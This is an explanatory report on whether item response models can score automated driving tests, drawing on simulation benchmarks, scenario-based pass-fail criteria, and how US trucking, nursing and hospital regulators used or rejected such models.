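Tests of automated driving can produce the same kind of table as tests of language models, so an item response model could score them. The scores could help developers compare systems that drove different scenarios. They would be a poor basis for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough for the road, because safety depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm a failure does. The acceptable failure rates are also too low for such a model to estimate reliably.

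### Scenarios as items

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. Most driving is uneventful and reveals little about the system, so developers also test on chosen scenarios, usually in simulation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as another car cutting in. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as the other car's speed, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. The paper comes from MUSICC, a British project that built an open-source scenario library for use in approving vehicles.

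The concrete scenario is the natural item because it is the only one of the three scenario types that a system can drive. But one functional scenario contains a practically endless number of concrete ones, and testers may never run most of them twice. An analyst could estimate one difficulty for the whole group, or predict each concrete scenario's difficulty from its speeds and distances, much as Truong and colleagues predicted a question's difficulty from its text. Runs that differ only slightly in speed would tend to fail together, which violates the assumption that results are independent given ability.

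The test-taker is one version of the software on a vehicle with a particular set of sensors. Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new test-taker, so the old results may no longer apply.

A pass can reasonably be defined in several ways. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares 17 driving systems on 220 simulated routes, five for each of 44 scenario types. A system passes a route by completing it with no infractions other than driving too slowly. The benchmark also reports a driving score out of 100, which gives credit for partial completion and deducts points for infractions.

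The definition can change which system looks better. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared four simulated drivers, each a set of braking rules meant to represent a skilled and attentive human. They took real situations from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each at ten different following distances. When another car cut in, a driver called CCHDM collided in 538 of 3,620 runs and one called Reg157 collided in 349. But if a pass means keeping the time to collision above one second, CCHDM failed 457 runs and Reg157 failed 2,249. (Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.)

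### How testers measure difficulty now

Testers usually judge a scenario's difficulty from its features or from how close a vehicle came to a crash. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, which outlines a testing standard, gives frequency, criticality and complexity as example criteria.

**Criticality** is how close a situation comes to a collision. Besides time to collision, testers use the brake threat number, which divides the braking a car needs by the braking it can achieve. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Both measures depend on the system as well as the scenario. A cautious system that slows down early may never come near a collision, so the same scenario looks less critical with it than with a system that reacts late.

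In *Scenario Complexity Calculation Model of Real Road Test*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate complexity as a weighted sum of 28 things a driver has to deal with, including road slope, fog, nearby vehicles and driver drowsiness. They derived the weights partly from how many stages of the driving system each element affects. On test drives in Cangzhou, China, the complexity index rose with the number of nearby objects and the car's speed, which they consider consistent with how human drivers perceive complexity. This is weak evidence because the formula adds points for both. They did not check whether vehicles failed more often in scenarios with a higher index.

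**Adversarial search** trains an opponent to challenge the tested vehicle. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a car that learns by trial and error to cut in front of the tested vehicle as dangerously as possible. Versions of this car saved at different stages of training, from mild to aggressive, are then used to train a final opponent whose aggressiveness can be set to any level. This level is the scenario's difficulty. But the opponent learns to exploit the weaknesses of one driving system, and a different manoeuvre may be harder for another system.

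*ManiLadder* (2026), a set of tasks for robot arms, comes closer to item response theory because it uses results to estimate difficulty. Its developers train one small reference system on every task in the same way, and count a task as harder if that system succeeds less often. They redesign any task that turns out too hard for its intended level. They state that the resulting difficulty does not hold for all systems.

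Calibration would use the results of many systems to estimate a scenario's difficulty, but testers could not score a new scenario until several systems had driven it. Features such as speed and distance are known beforehand, so a complexity index may be most useful for predicting difficulties that testers later check against results.

#### Is a hard scenario hard for every system?

The results from de Gelder and Op den Camp show how badly a single difficulty can fit. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower car.

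| Simulated driver | Another car cuts in | Car ahead cuts out | Car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | 9.6% | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| CCHDM | 14.9% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| RSS | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| FSM | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A braking car ahead is about 2.1 logits harder than a cut-in for Reg157, but about 4.2 logits easier for RSS. Reg157 and CCHDM do not account for the other car's deceleration, so they start braking too late, while RSS and FSM respond earlier. This is an extreme case of differential item functioning. Complete driving systems are much more sophisticated than these braking rules and may differ less, but a weakness in one part of a system could have a similar effect.

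Difficulty also depends on how the simulator represents the scenario. When de Gelder and Op den Camp simplified the recorded situations, different runs failed. For example, treating a lane change as instantaneous gave the vehicle less time to react, which generally produced near-collisions that did not occur in the full version. An evaluator would therefore have to recalibrate the items after changing the simulator or the scenario description.

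### What happened with learner drivers?

Researchers in the Netherlands considered item response models for human drivers well before anyone proposed them for automated ones. *Assessment in Driving Simulators*, by Kappé, de Penning and colleagues, describes a three-year project that began in October 2008 and included the Dutch licensing authority as a partner. The researchers planned about 50 short traffic situations, such as merging onto a motorway with a truck in the next lane. Instructors and examiners would rate the learners' performance, and an item response model would combine the ratings and estimate each situation's difficulty. The simulator would then choose each new situation to suit the learner's estimated ability.

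This was only a plan, but it shows two advantages of testing people. Driving schools could supply hundreds of learners for every item, whereas few companies make automated driving systems. The learners would also all meet the same scripted traffic. As a reason for caution about simulators, the paper cites an earlier study of 804 learners, in which making fewer steering errors in the simulator correlated only 0.18 with passing the real test first time.

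*Developing Driving Task Scenarios for Developmentally Tailored Driving Assessments* (Roelofs, van Onna and Brookhuis, 2011) reports on a set of 55 scenarios. The researchers filmed 39 learners and selected situations in which the learner made an error or nearly did. Eight experienced instructors watched the videos and estimated how many times out of ten a learner would handle each situation safely and without help, both early in training and at the end. The estimates averaged 19% for early in training and 74% for the end, a difference of about 2.5 logits.

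They fitted the 1PL to these estimates, and it matched them reasonably well. No predicted chance was more than 20 percentage points from the instructors' average, though 19% of the predictions were more than 10 points away. But the estimates were experts' opinions, not the results of learners attempting the scenarios, and expert opinions can differ from actual results, as they did on GPQA-Diamond.

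Even according to the instructors, the scenarios differed little in difficulty. Stage of training accounted for 81% of the variation in the estimates, on the logit scale, and the choice of scenario for 14%. Only five of the 55 scenarios were significantly easier or harder than average, so adjusting for difficulty would hardly have changed a learner's score. Roelofs and colleagues also found no clear relationship between difficulty and the type of complication, such as a blocked view or a lack of space. This is a reason for caution about complexity indices, which assume that such features add up predictably. However, the study was small, and a blocked view can be a minor nuisance or a serious danger.

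### The closest real examples

Nobody appears to have fitted an item response model to real test results from several automated driving systems. Kang's driving example used simulated passes and failures, and the closest example with real results comes from robotics.

#### Robot arms

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, combined four benchmarks in which simulated robot arms do things such as stack bowls or put an apple in a drawer. Their data cover 44 systems, 212 tasks and 395,092 trials. Many systems had taken only one benchmark, but 25 had taken at least two and so provided links. The formula is

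P = σ((μ + γ − β) / 174),

where μ is a system's general ability, β is the task's difficulty, and both are in chess-rating points, about 174 to the logit. The extra term γ is the system's advantage or disadvantage in a particular setting, such as one benchmark or one type of robot. Developers often train a separate version of a system for each benchmark, so the 1PL without this term would fit badly. One system, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97% of trials on the oldest benchmark, but its level there was 657 points (3.8 logits) above its level on the newest. It ranked only 38th in general ability.

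To test the method, Yang, Goh and colleagues hid all of a system's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for a simple prediction based on other systems' results on the same tasks. Letting discrimination vary made almost no difference. The results are evidence that the approach can connect different physical tests, at least in simulation.

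For all 69 tasks that had both an ordinary version and one with a randomised scene, the randomised version had the higher difficulty score. On one benchmark, the median increase was 424 points, which reduces a 50% chance of success to 8%. A driving evaluator could measure the effect of rain or darkness in the same way, by running the same scenarios with and without it.

Linking the benchmarks requires assuming that seven reference systems, on average, do as well on every benchmark as their general ability implies. This assumption cannot be tested with the data. If training for one benchmark helped all seven systems on it, its tasks would look too easy compared with those in other benchmarks. The same problem would arise if driving companies tuned their systems to an official set of scenarios.

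#### Results from driving simulators

*Bench2Drive-Plan* already has the kind of data that an item response model needs. Broadly, the same scenarios were difficult for all five systems that receive exact information about their surroundings. They tended to do well when joining slow traffic and badly at junctions without traffic lights. This is encouraging for a common scale, but there were large exceptions. PLUTO had the highest overall driving score, at 65 compared with 59 for Diffusion Planner. On two types of roadworks, however, PLUTO scored 13 and 23, while Diffusion Planner scored 66 and 72. Each roadworks score is an average over only five routes, but a similar gap on two related scenarios is less likely to be luck than a gap on one.

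*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found even sharper contrasts among eight systems. CaRL scored 100 on leaving a parking space and 18 on turning left at traffic lights, while Diffusion-Planner scored 1.5 on the first task and 100 on the second. A single ability score for each system can't reproduce that pattern, and an average would hide it. A developer deciding what to fix, or an authority deciding where a vehicle may drive, needs the separate results.

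An item response model would also add little to the ranking on Bench2Drive, because all 17 systems drove the same 220 routes, and 17 systems are too few to calibrate the items well. The model would be more useful if companies tested on different but overlapping sets of scenarios.

### Why is ability not the same as risk?

Two hypothetical systems, X and Y, have easy and hard encounters on the road. X fails in 1 of 1,000 easy encounters and 1 of 100 hard ones. Y fails in 1 of 10,000 easy encounters and 5 of 100 hard ones. The table shows the number of failures per million encounters for three mixtures of easy and hard encounters.

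| Share of encounters that are easy | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,090 | 599 |
| 97.8% | about 1,200 | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 25,050 |

If 99% of encounters are easy, Y fails about half as often as X, even though it is five times as likely to fail in a hard one. X would look far better on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard scenarios, which might be used to find weaknesses. Both rankings are correct for their own mix of scenarios, but only the first describes failures on these roads.

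Accounting for severity can reverse the result again. If a failure in a hard encounter does ten times as much harm as one in an easy encounter, Y causes about 2.6 times as much harm as X, even when 99% of encounters are easy.

The 1PL cannot describe both systems, because the hard encounters are 2.3 logits harder than the easy ones for X and 6.3 logits harder for Y. If the 1PL did fit, the system with the higher ability would fail less often in every situation and would therefore be safer on any mixture of roads. But its ability would still not measure how safe it was. To calculate that, an analyst would have to multiply the chance of failure in each situation by how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure causes, then add up the products.

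The MUSICC method includes exposure directly. A regulator sets λ, the highest tolerable rate of outcomes at or above a given severity, per hour of driving. If a functional scenario occurs e times per hour, a system may have such an outcome in at most λ / e of its runs. With a limit of one serious outcome in 10 million hours, a system may have at most one in 10 million runs of a scenario that occurs once an hour, or one in 10,000 runs of a scenario that occurs once in 1,000 hours. The limit applies to each functional scenario separately, so the total risk also depends on how many there are. A hundred scenarios, each at its limit, would together produce a hundred times the tolerated rate.

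Myers and Saigol require testers to draw the concrete scenarios within each functional scenario according to how often they occur on the road, which conflicts with adaptive testing. Adaptive testing chooses the scenarios that the system has about an even chance of passing, so the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in normal driving. A tester can include more of the dangerous cases, but must then weight each result by how often the case occurs on the road. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that importance sampling, a well-known method of this kind, reduces the number of simulations needed.

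#### How crash statistics adjust for exposure

Analysts who compare crash rates on real roads face a similar problem, because different vehicles drive in different places. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, and drive equal distances on both, so their overall rate is 2.5. If a driverless taxi fleet works only on city streets and has two crashes per million miles, its rate is 20% below the overall human rate, but 50% below the human rate on city streets. If the fleet drove only on motorways, a rate of two would be twice the human rate there.

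Human crash rates serve as the item difficulties in this calculation. Unlike an item response model, the calculation does not assume a particular curve shape, and it counts real crashes as often as they happen. But the analyst can only adjust for conditions that both data sets record. If they don't both record weather, a fleet that does not drive in snowstorms may look safer than it is. A fleet that reports every scrape may look less safe than it is, because people often do not report minor crashes to the police. The roads that are dangerous for people may also differ from those that are dangerous for an automated system.

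The biggest limitation is the amount of driving needed to study the worst crashes. Myers and Saigol derive a rate of 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving in the United Kingdom. A fleet would need to drive about 18 million hours without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below this. Crash statistics are also available only after vehicles are on the road, so they cannot replace testing beforehand.

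### Very low failure rates

Simulated testing has the same problem. Myers and Saigol consider a common situation in which the tolerated rate of severe outcomes is one in 10 million runs. A system exactly at this limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a severe outcome, so doing so does not show that a system is better than the limit. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30 million runs without a severe outcome. Two severe outcomes in 10 million runs would not prove that a system was worse than the limit either, since a system at the limit has a 26% chance of at least two.

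An item response model seems to let a tester run fewer tests by estimating a system's ability on hard scenarios, where failures are common, and using the curve to predict its failure rate in easy ones. If the required failure rate in an easy scenario is 1 in 3 million and the discrimination is 1, the system's ability has to be about 15 logits above the scenario's difficulty, since ln(3,000,000) ≈ 14.9. But the tests would mostly involve scenarios within two or three logits of the system's ability.

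That leaves a gap of more than ten logits in which nobody has checked the curve. With suitable scaling, the logistic curve and Lord's older one, based on the bell curve, never differ by more than about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell them apart with ordinary test results. But at 14.9 logits, the logistic curve predicts one failure in 3 million, while Lord's predicts about one in a billion billion.

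Small errors in discrimination matter too. If the true discrimination is 0.9 rather than 1, the predicted failure rate at the same distance rises from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 675,000. Success may also have a ceiling. If a software fault disables the system in 1 of 10,000 encounters regardless of the scenario, its failure rate cannot fall below 1 in 10,000, however high its estimated ability. A test with a few thousand hard scenarios would almost certainly not reveal this, because one extra failure would not stand out among the many ordinary ones.

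Yang, Goh and colleagues grouped their robotics predictions for hidden benchmarks by the gap between ability and difficulty, and observed scores differed from predicted ones by 2.9 percentage points on average. That is precise enough for comparing robots that often fail, but the error is almost 90,000 times the failure rate of 1 in 3 million.

The curve could still help testers choose which scenarios to investigate. If a system does badly in scenarios that should be easy for it, testers can run more like them and measure the failure rate directly.

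### Failures that successes should not offset

Under the 1PL, two systems that each pass 999 of the same 1,000 scenarios get the same ability estimate, even if one drifted over a lane marking in its only failure and the other drove into a pedestrian. The 2PL's weights don't measure harm either. An analyst could use several grades of outcome instead of pass and fail, but good results in other scenarios would still compensate for the worst one.

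The MUSICC criteria deal with this by using two kinds of rule:

- **Prescriptive rules** apply where everyone else on the road behaves reasonably. In those conditions, the system must not cause a collision and must obey traffic law. Breaking one of these rules in a single scenario indicates a design flaw, and the whole system fails the assessment.
- **Risk-based rules** apply where some bad outcomes may be unavoidable, for example when another driver runs a red light. They also cover safety margins and consideration for other road users. Each run gets a severity level, and the system fails if severe outcomes are too frequent.

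Each frequency limit counts every outcome at or above a given severity. Otherwise, a system about to fail for following other cars too closely could improve its result by colliding with one, because the collision would be counted in a different category.

A difficulty-adjusted score could not replace the prescriptive rules, but an evaluator could use one to compare systems that had already passed them. Someone would still have to decide which failures are unacceptable. Myers and Saigol leave the detailed rules and the tolerable rates to others, and do not say whether a regulator should ever approve a system with a known flaw. As far as they knew when they published their criteria, nobody had used MUSICC in a real test of an automated driving system.

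#### How a consumer rating sets its points

Consumer ratings usually let good results compensate for bad ones. One example is the *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* from ASEAN NCAP, a programme that rates new cars in Southeast Asia. The protocol covers driver assistance, where a person must supervise the car at all times, not automated driving systems.

The protocol fixes the points in advance. On the highway test, each of four conditions is worth 17 points: joining and leaving the highway, each with and without another vehicle in the way. Stop-and-go traffic and choosing the right route on a ramp are worth 16 points each. A car gets all the points for a condition if it completes the task without help, 60% if it hands over to the driver properly, and none if it fails without warning or collides. The protocol deducts up to 12 points in total for mistakes such as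 speeding or changing lanes without signaling. A final score of 80% or more earns the top rating, "Good".

Joining a highway earns the same points whether or not another vehicle is in the way, although it is presumably harder when one is. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the 1PL also gives no extra credit for harder conditions when every car attempts the same ones. But the test takes place on public roads, where one car may meet much heavier traffic than another. An item response model could adjust for this if the testers recorded the traffic in each run and enough cars had driven in similar conditions.

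The larger problem is that a car can fail dangerously and still score well. A car that fails every time it has to merge with another vehicle in the way loses 17 points, and can still be rated "Good" with 83. If a car meets the same condition several times, ASEAN NCAP drops the worst 10% of the results, and always at least one. In five attempts at a merge, the car could therefore fail to detect another vehicle once, forcing the driver to intervene to prevent a crash, and still receive full points. Adjusting for traffic would make the comparison between cars fairer, but the score would still leave out that failure.

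## What happened when other safety regulators considered or used such models?

The US regulator of trucking companies considered an item response model for more than five years and rejected it in 2023. US nursing regulators have used one in their licensing exam since 1994. The agency that rates US hospitals used a related model from 2016 to 2021, then replaced it with simple averages.

### How the United States scores trucking companies

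The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates motor carriers, the companies that run trucks and buses between states. It has more than 760,000 carriers to assess, far too many to investigate each one, so since December 2010 it has used a scoring system to decide which to warn or investigate. Most of the data come from roadside inspections, in which an inspector checks a vehicle, its driver and the driver's records.

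FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes how the agency calculates carriers' scores. The system sorts violations into categories such as unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and working hours. Each type of violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, and recent violations count for more. For unsafe driving, FMCSA adds up the weighted violations and divides by the number of vehicles, adjusted for how far they travel. Suppose a carrier with ten trucks had two violations in the past six months, each with a severity of 5. Violations that recent count triple, so the total is 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. With a mileage adjustment of 1, the carrier's score is 30 ÷ 10 = 3. FMCSA then ranks the carrier against others with a similar number of inspections that found violations. For most freight carriers, ranking at or above the 65th percentile for unsafe driving may lead to a warning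 letter or an investigation.

The carriers the system flagged had a crash rate 61% higher than the others, according to FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023). But many carriers thought the scores were unfair, and in December 2015 Congress removed freight carriers' percentiles from the public website and ordered an outside review. Congress asked whether the scores predicted crashes, whether the weights matched the real risks, and whether small carriers' scores were as precise as large ones'. It also asked about crashes that were not the carrier's fault, and about differences between states in how often inspectors report violations.

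### What the National Academies proposed

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conducted the review. Their panel found the existing system defensible, but its report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), recommended that FMCSA develop an item response model within two years and adopt it only if it performed well.

In the proposed model, carriers are the test-takers and 899 types of violation are the items. The chance that an inspection finds a given violation is

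P = σ(β − αθ),

where θ is the carrier's safety, β sets how common the violation is at an average carrier, and α is how strongly the violation is related to safety. If a pass means that the inspector does not find the violation, this is the 2PL, with α as the discrimination. Estimates of α would replace the severity weights, although the agency could still use experts' opinions as priors.

A separate formula predicts a carrier's number of inspections from its mileage and features such as its cargo and where it operates. The panel also described an optional link between the number of inspections and θ, because speeding often prompts an inspection.

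#### Ranking carriers by probability

Some carriers have thousands of inspections and others have one or two. The panel therefore wanted to rank carriers by the probability that they were truly among the worst, instead of by their estimated scores. The National Academies illustrate this with five invented carriers, where higher scores are worse and the agency will act against two of the five.

| Carrier | Estimated score | Probability of being among the worst 40% |
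|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 10% |

Carrier 2 has a worse score than carrier 3, but its score is much less certain, so the agency would act against carriers 1 and 3. (The probabilities are only illustrative. If exactly two of the five carriers can be among the worst, they should add up to 2, not 2.88.)

#### A trial on 865 carriers

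An appendix, *Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus, 2017), fits a simple version of the model to real data on 865 carriers with at least 100 vehicles each, using 35 types of unsafe driving violation. In this version, a higher θ means a less safe carrier. The table gives four of the violations, with chances calculated from the published estimates.

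| Violation | Times recorded | α | Chance per inspection, average carrier | Chance per inspection, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, 6–10 mph over the limit | 18,946 | 0.76 | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Speeding, 15 mph or more over | 3,549 | 0.46 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Following too closely | 3,010 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Not wearing a seat belt | 6,532 | 0.63 | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The two speeding violations show a problem with using discrimination as a severity weight. Driving 15 mph over the limit is more dangerous than driving 6 mph over, but would count only about 60% as much towards a carrier's score. Discrimination measures how closely a violation is associated with a carrier's other violations, not how much harm it can do. The agency could correct this with a strong prior, but every such correction brings back the expert judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

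The model also added little to a simple count, since Spertus found that θ more or less reproduced the number of unsafe driving violations per inspection. The correlation between θ and the carriers' crash rates was only 0.23. Spertus calls this a toy model, and it left out the small carriers that are hardest to score, so its results are weak evidence of how well the full model would have worked.

### Why the agency refused

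The work took much longer than planned. FMCSA had already proposed other changes to its scores, and Safe Home Alabama's *FMCSA Outlines New Data Model to be Tested in September* reports that the agency withdrew them to make way for a small trial of the new model. FMCSA planned to finish full-scale modelling by summer 2019, according to its slides, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*. Nearly four years after the recommendation, FMCSA had still not made a decision, according to Transport Topics' *Delays Continue for Potential New FMCSA System to Score Carrier Safety*.

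In February 2023, FMCSA announced that it would not adopt the model, because it was too complex and would reduce transparency without improving safety. Most of the agency's five reasons concern the version it built more than item response theory itself.

#### Bias towards small carriers

FMCSA found that the model was heavily biased towards flagging small carriers that had few inspections with violations and did little driving. The National Academies had warned of the opposite, that the agency would rarely flag small carriers if it ranked carriers by probability, because small carriers' scores are so uncertain. They suggested comparing small carriers only with one another to find the unsafe ones. FMCSA's finding may differ from the warning because of how the agency ranked the carriers.

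FMCSA also tried the new model with the old system's minimum data requirements and its rule of comparing carriers only with others that have a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes. The results were then similar to the old system's. This means the bias could be fixed, but it also weakens the case for switching, because a more complicated model that flags much the same carriers has to offer some other benefit.

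#### No adjustment for time on the road

The model did not adjust unsafe driving scores for mileage or number of vehicles, and the carriers it flagged in that category had much lower crash rates than those the old system flagged. The lower crash rates are FMCSA's most serious evidence against the model, since the scores are meant to find carriers that are likely to crash.

Suppose two carriers each drive 5 million miles, and police stop each of them five times for speeding. The first also has 45 routine inspections that find nothing, while the second has no routine inspections. Both have one violation per million miles, but the first has a violation in 10% of its inspections and the second in 100%. A model that counts violations per inspection will rate the second carrier as far less safe. This effect may have caused some of the bias towards carriers with few inspections.

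Item response theory does not require this choice. Spertus had pointed out that mileage might be a better basis for unsafe driving violations and that the model could use it. The adjustment would be similar to the one for exposure in crash statistics.

#### Results that carriers could not follow

FMCSA also objected that most carriers and members of the public would not understand the model. Its scores required advanced knowledge of statistics, while the old ones need only simple arithmetic.

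The National Academies had listed greater transparency as one of the model's advantages, but its panel and FMCSA seem to have meant different things by transparency. The panel wanted weights that came from data by a stated procedure, with the uncertainty of each score made clear, so that other statisticians could check the work. FMCSA wanted a carrier to be able to see why it had been flagged. A model can meet the panel's standard without meeting FMCSA's, so FMCSA's objection does apply to the method itself.

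#### Scores that carriers could not calculate

According to FMCSA, a carrier could not calculate its own result because the model had to process all carriers at once. The carrier therefore could not see how a particular violation had affected its status or how to improve it.

This is true when an analyst estimates all the numbers together, but it is avoidable. FMCSA could have estimated α and β once a year and published them. A carrier could then have calculated its own θ with a spreadsheet and seen how removing a violation would change it. It still could not have calculated its percentile, which depends on other carriers' scores, but that is also true of the old system.

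#### Four weeks of computing

The model took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the old system. FMCSA updates its scores every month, so there would have been almost no time to correct a mistake and start again.

Fixing α and β for a year would have solved most of this problem too, because scoring a carrier is quick once those values are known. But the weights would have adapted more slowly, and the panel had wanted them re-estimated monthly to follow changes in the data. The panel had also warned that a model with 20 to 30 million observations would need specialist statisticians and possibly new software.

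### How experts and the industry responded

Before the decision, some had already doubted that the model would suit the industry. When asked whether it would be better than other models, the statistician Nell Sedransk answered in *About item response theory models and how they work* that "it depends", because the data are complex and carriers differ so much from one another. In its briefing *What is IRT* (2021), OOIDA, an association of truckers who own their vehicles, warned that the violations in the model must have a credible relationship with safety. A simple count of violations would have the same problem if they did not.

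Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA's Rejection of IRT* reported the views of three members of the National Academies panel, Joel Greenhouse, Sharon-Lise Normand and Michael Cohen. They called FMCSA's smaller changes a positive step but regretted the loss of a single framework that accounts for uncertainty. They also criticised the agency for doing the modelling in-house, without experts who had built such models for health care and education. FMCSA says that it paid for advice from a standing committee of experts and from specialists in large item response models. Both accounts may be true, since experts can advise on a model without building it.

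People in the trucking industry mostly accepted the decision. Dan Horvath of the American Trucking Associations said the model had shown promise but that any method should be simple to explain. Sean Garney, a consultant, thought it had academic potential but needed data that FMCSA could not get. Brenda Lantz, who had served on the committee, understood the practical problems and was pleased that the trial had led to improvements in the old system.

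Steve Bryan, who runs a company that helps carriers protect their reputations, disagreed. Bryan said that a previous employer, SambaSafety, had built an item response model for carriers and that it worked, and argued that people trust IQ and credit scores without knowing how to calculate them. Credit scores are a doubtful example because they usually come from other kinds of statistical model, and because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is roughly what FMCSA wanted to be able to tell carriers.

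### The replacement is still waiting

FMCSA used what it had learned from the trial to revise the old system. A factor analysis showed that drug and alcohol violations tended to occur at the same carriers as unsafe driving violations, so the agency merged the two categories. It also split the vehicle maintenance category in two, separating faults that a driver could notice from the rest. Finally, it combined 973 types of violation into 116 groups.

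The agency confirmed most of these changes in November 2024. FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) reports that only seven commenters mentioned the agency's rejection of the item response model. Five supported the rejection. OOIDA accepted that the model was difficult to apply but worried that the agency had not properly considered the panel's other recommendations. The Truck Safety Coalition, the only one to disagree outright, wanted FMCSA to run the model alongside the existing system.

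The revised system replaces the ten severity weights with two. FMCSA found that a customised weight for each violation mattered less than whether the violation had occurred, which fits Spertus's finding that the model nearly reproduced a simple count. In tests on past data, the carriers flagged by the revised system had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, about 10% more than those flagged by the old one. The national rate was 5.00.

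A carrier's score still depends partly on where it drives, because some states inspect more trucks and record more violations than others. The National Academies had suggested adjusting for this within the model. FMCSA tested an adjustment and decided it did not help identify high-risk carriers. The agency also objected that an adjustment would undermine states' efforts to adapt enforcement to local problems, which it funds through grants.

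The revised system was still not in force in June 2026. The methodology that FMCSA published that month has the original seven categories, the weights from 1 to 10 and the old groups of carriers. In FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026*, Sue Lawless, a former chief safety officer of FMCSA, urged the agency to "pull the trigger" that year, but it does not appear to have done so yet. This much simpler change has also taken years, so complexity cannot be the only reason for the slow progress.

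### The exam that licenses nurses

To become a nurse in the United States, a person has to pass an exam called the NCLEX. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, an organisation of the regulators who issue the licences, made it an adaptive test based on the Rasch model in 1994. Some questions have offered partial credit since 2023, which requires an extension of the basic model. The exam for registered nurses has between 85 and 150 questions, and ends in one of three ways:

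- **The result is clear.** After the minimum number of questions, the exam stops once it is 95% certain that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.
- **The questions run out.** The candidate passes if the final ability estimate is above the standard.
- **The time runs out.** The final estimate decides the result, but a candidate who has not answered the minimum number of questions fails.

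Fifteen of the questions are unscored trials of new items, so a candidate who stops at 85 has answered 70 scored questions. If all 70 were marked right or wrong and matched the candidate's ability, the standard error would be about 0.24 logits. The estimate would have to be about 0.4 logits above the standard for 95% certainty of a pass. Someone at that level has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty is exactly at the standard.

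A pass rate would be almost useless in an adaptive test, because strong and weak candidates both get about half their questions right.

People have to judge how able a nurse must be, because the model cannot determine this. A panel of nurses estimates the chance that a barely competent new nurse would answer each of a set of questions correctly. If they estimate 60% for a question, the Rasch model places that nurse 0.4 logits above the question's difficulty, and averaging over many questions gives a suggested standard. The council's board also considers surveys of employers and educators, and reviews the standard every three years. In 2013 it raised the standard for registered nurses modestly, from −0.16 to 0.00 logits. On a question whose difficulty equals the new standard, a candidate exactly at the old standard has a 46% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% for a candidate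 at the new one.

Candidates cannot recalculate their results, because the questions and their difficulties are secret. Those who fail receive a report showing whether they were below, near or above the standard in each subject, and they can take the exam again.

### The hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, began giving hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars in July 2016. It sorted about 60 measures, such as death rates and patients' opinions, into seven groups. For each group, CMS used a statistical model in which a single hidden level of quality influenced all the measures. Each measure had a loading, which worked like discrimination in the 2PL, although this was not strictly an item response model because the results were mostly rates instead of passes and failures. Measures that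 moved closely with the hidden level counted for more, and CMS re-estimated the loadings for each release.

This made the ratings unstable when the measures in a group had little in common. Suppose a hospital is one standard deviation better than average on measure A and one worse on measure B. If the model gives A 90% of the weight, the hospital scores +0.8. If new data lead the model to give B 90% instead, the hospital scores −0.8, although its own results have not changed. With equal weights, it would score zero both times.

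Something similar happened in the patient safety group. A measure that combined several kinds of complication had dominated the group, but in the ratings planned for July 2018, the measure of complications after hip and knee replacements dominated instead. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three, and blamed the new weights. CMS postponed the release.

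For the 2021 ratings, CMS replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each group. It wanted ratings that hospitals could understand and that changed less between releases. A hospital can now see in advance how much each measure counts. Its stars still depend on how other hospitals perform, because CMS uses all the hospitals' scores to set the cutoffs between star levels. CMS also merged three of the groups and began comparing hospitals that report similar amounts of data, so changes in a hospital's stars that year cannot be attributed to the averages alone.

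Equal weights also have faults. If two measures capture nearly the same thing, it counts twice, and an imprecise measure counts as much as a precise one. CMS accepted these faults to have a rule that stays the same.

### Why did the model last in one case and not the others?

| | Trucking companies | Nurses | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the items? | Inspectors decide whom to stop and what to record | The exam's owners write, test and assign every question | CMS chooses the measures, but hospitals treat different patients |
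| How many are scored? | Over 760,000 carriers, many with few inspections | Hundreds of thousands of candidates a year, each with at least 70 scored questions | A few thousand hospitals |
| What is at stake? | A warning or an investigation | A licence to work | Public reputation |
| What would have to be explained? | Why the carrier was flagged | Why the candidate fell short of a fixed standard | Why the stars changed |

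The amount of data on each test-taker explains the difference between these cases better than the number of test-takers, which was highest for FMCSA. Every nurse answers dozens of suitable questions, while a small carrier may have a single inspection.

High stakes did not rule out the model either, since the nursing exam is the only one of the three scores that kept its model, and it has the most direct consequences for the person scored.

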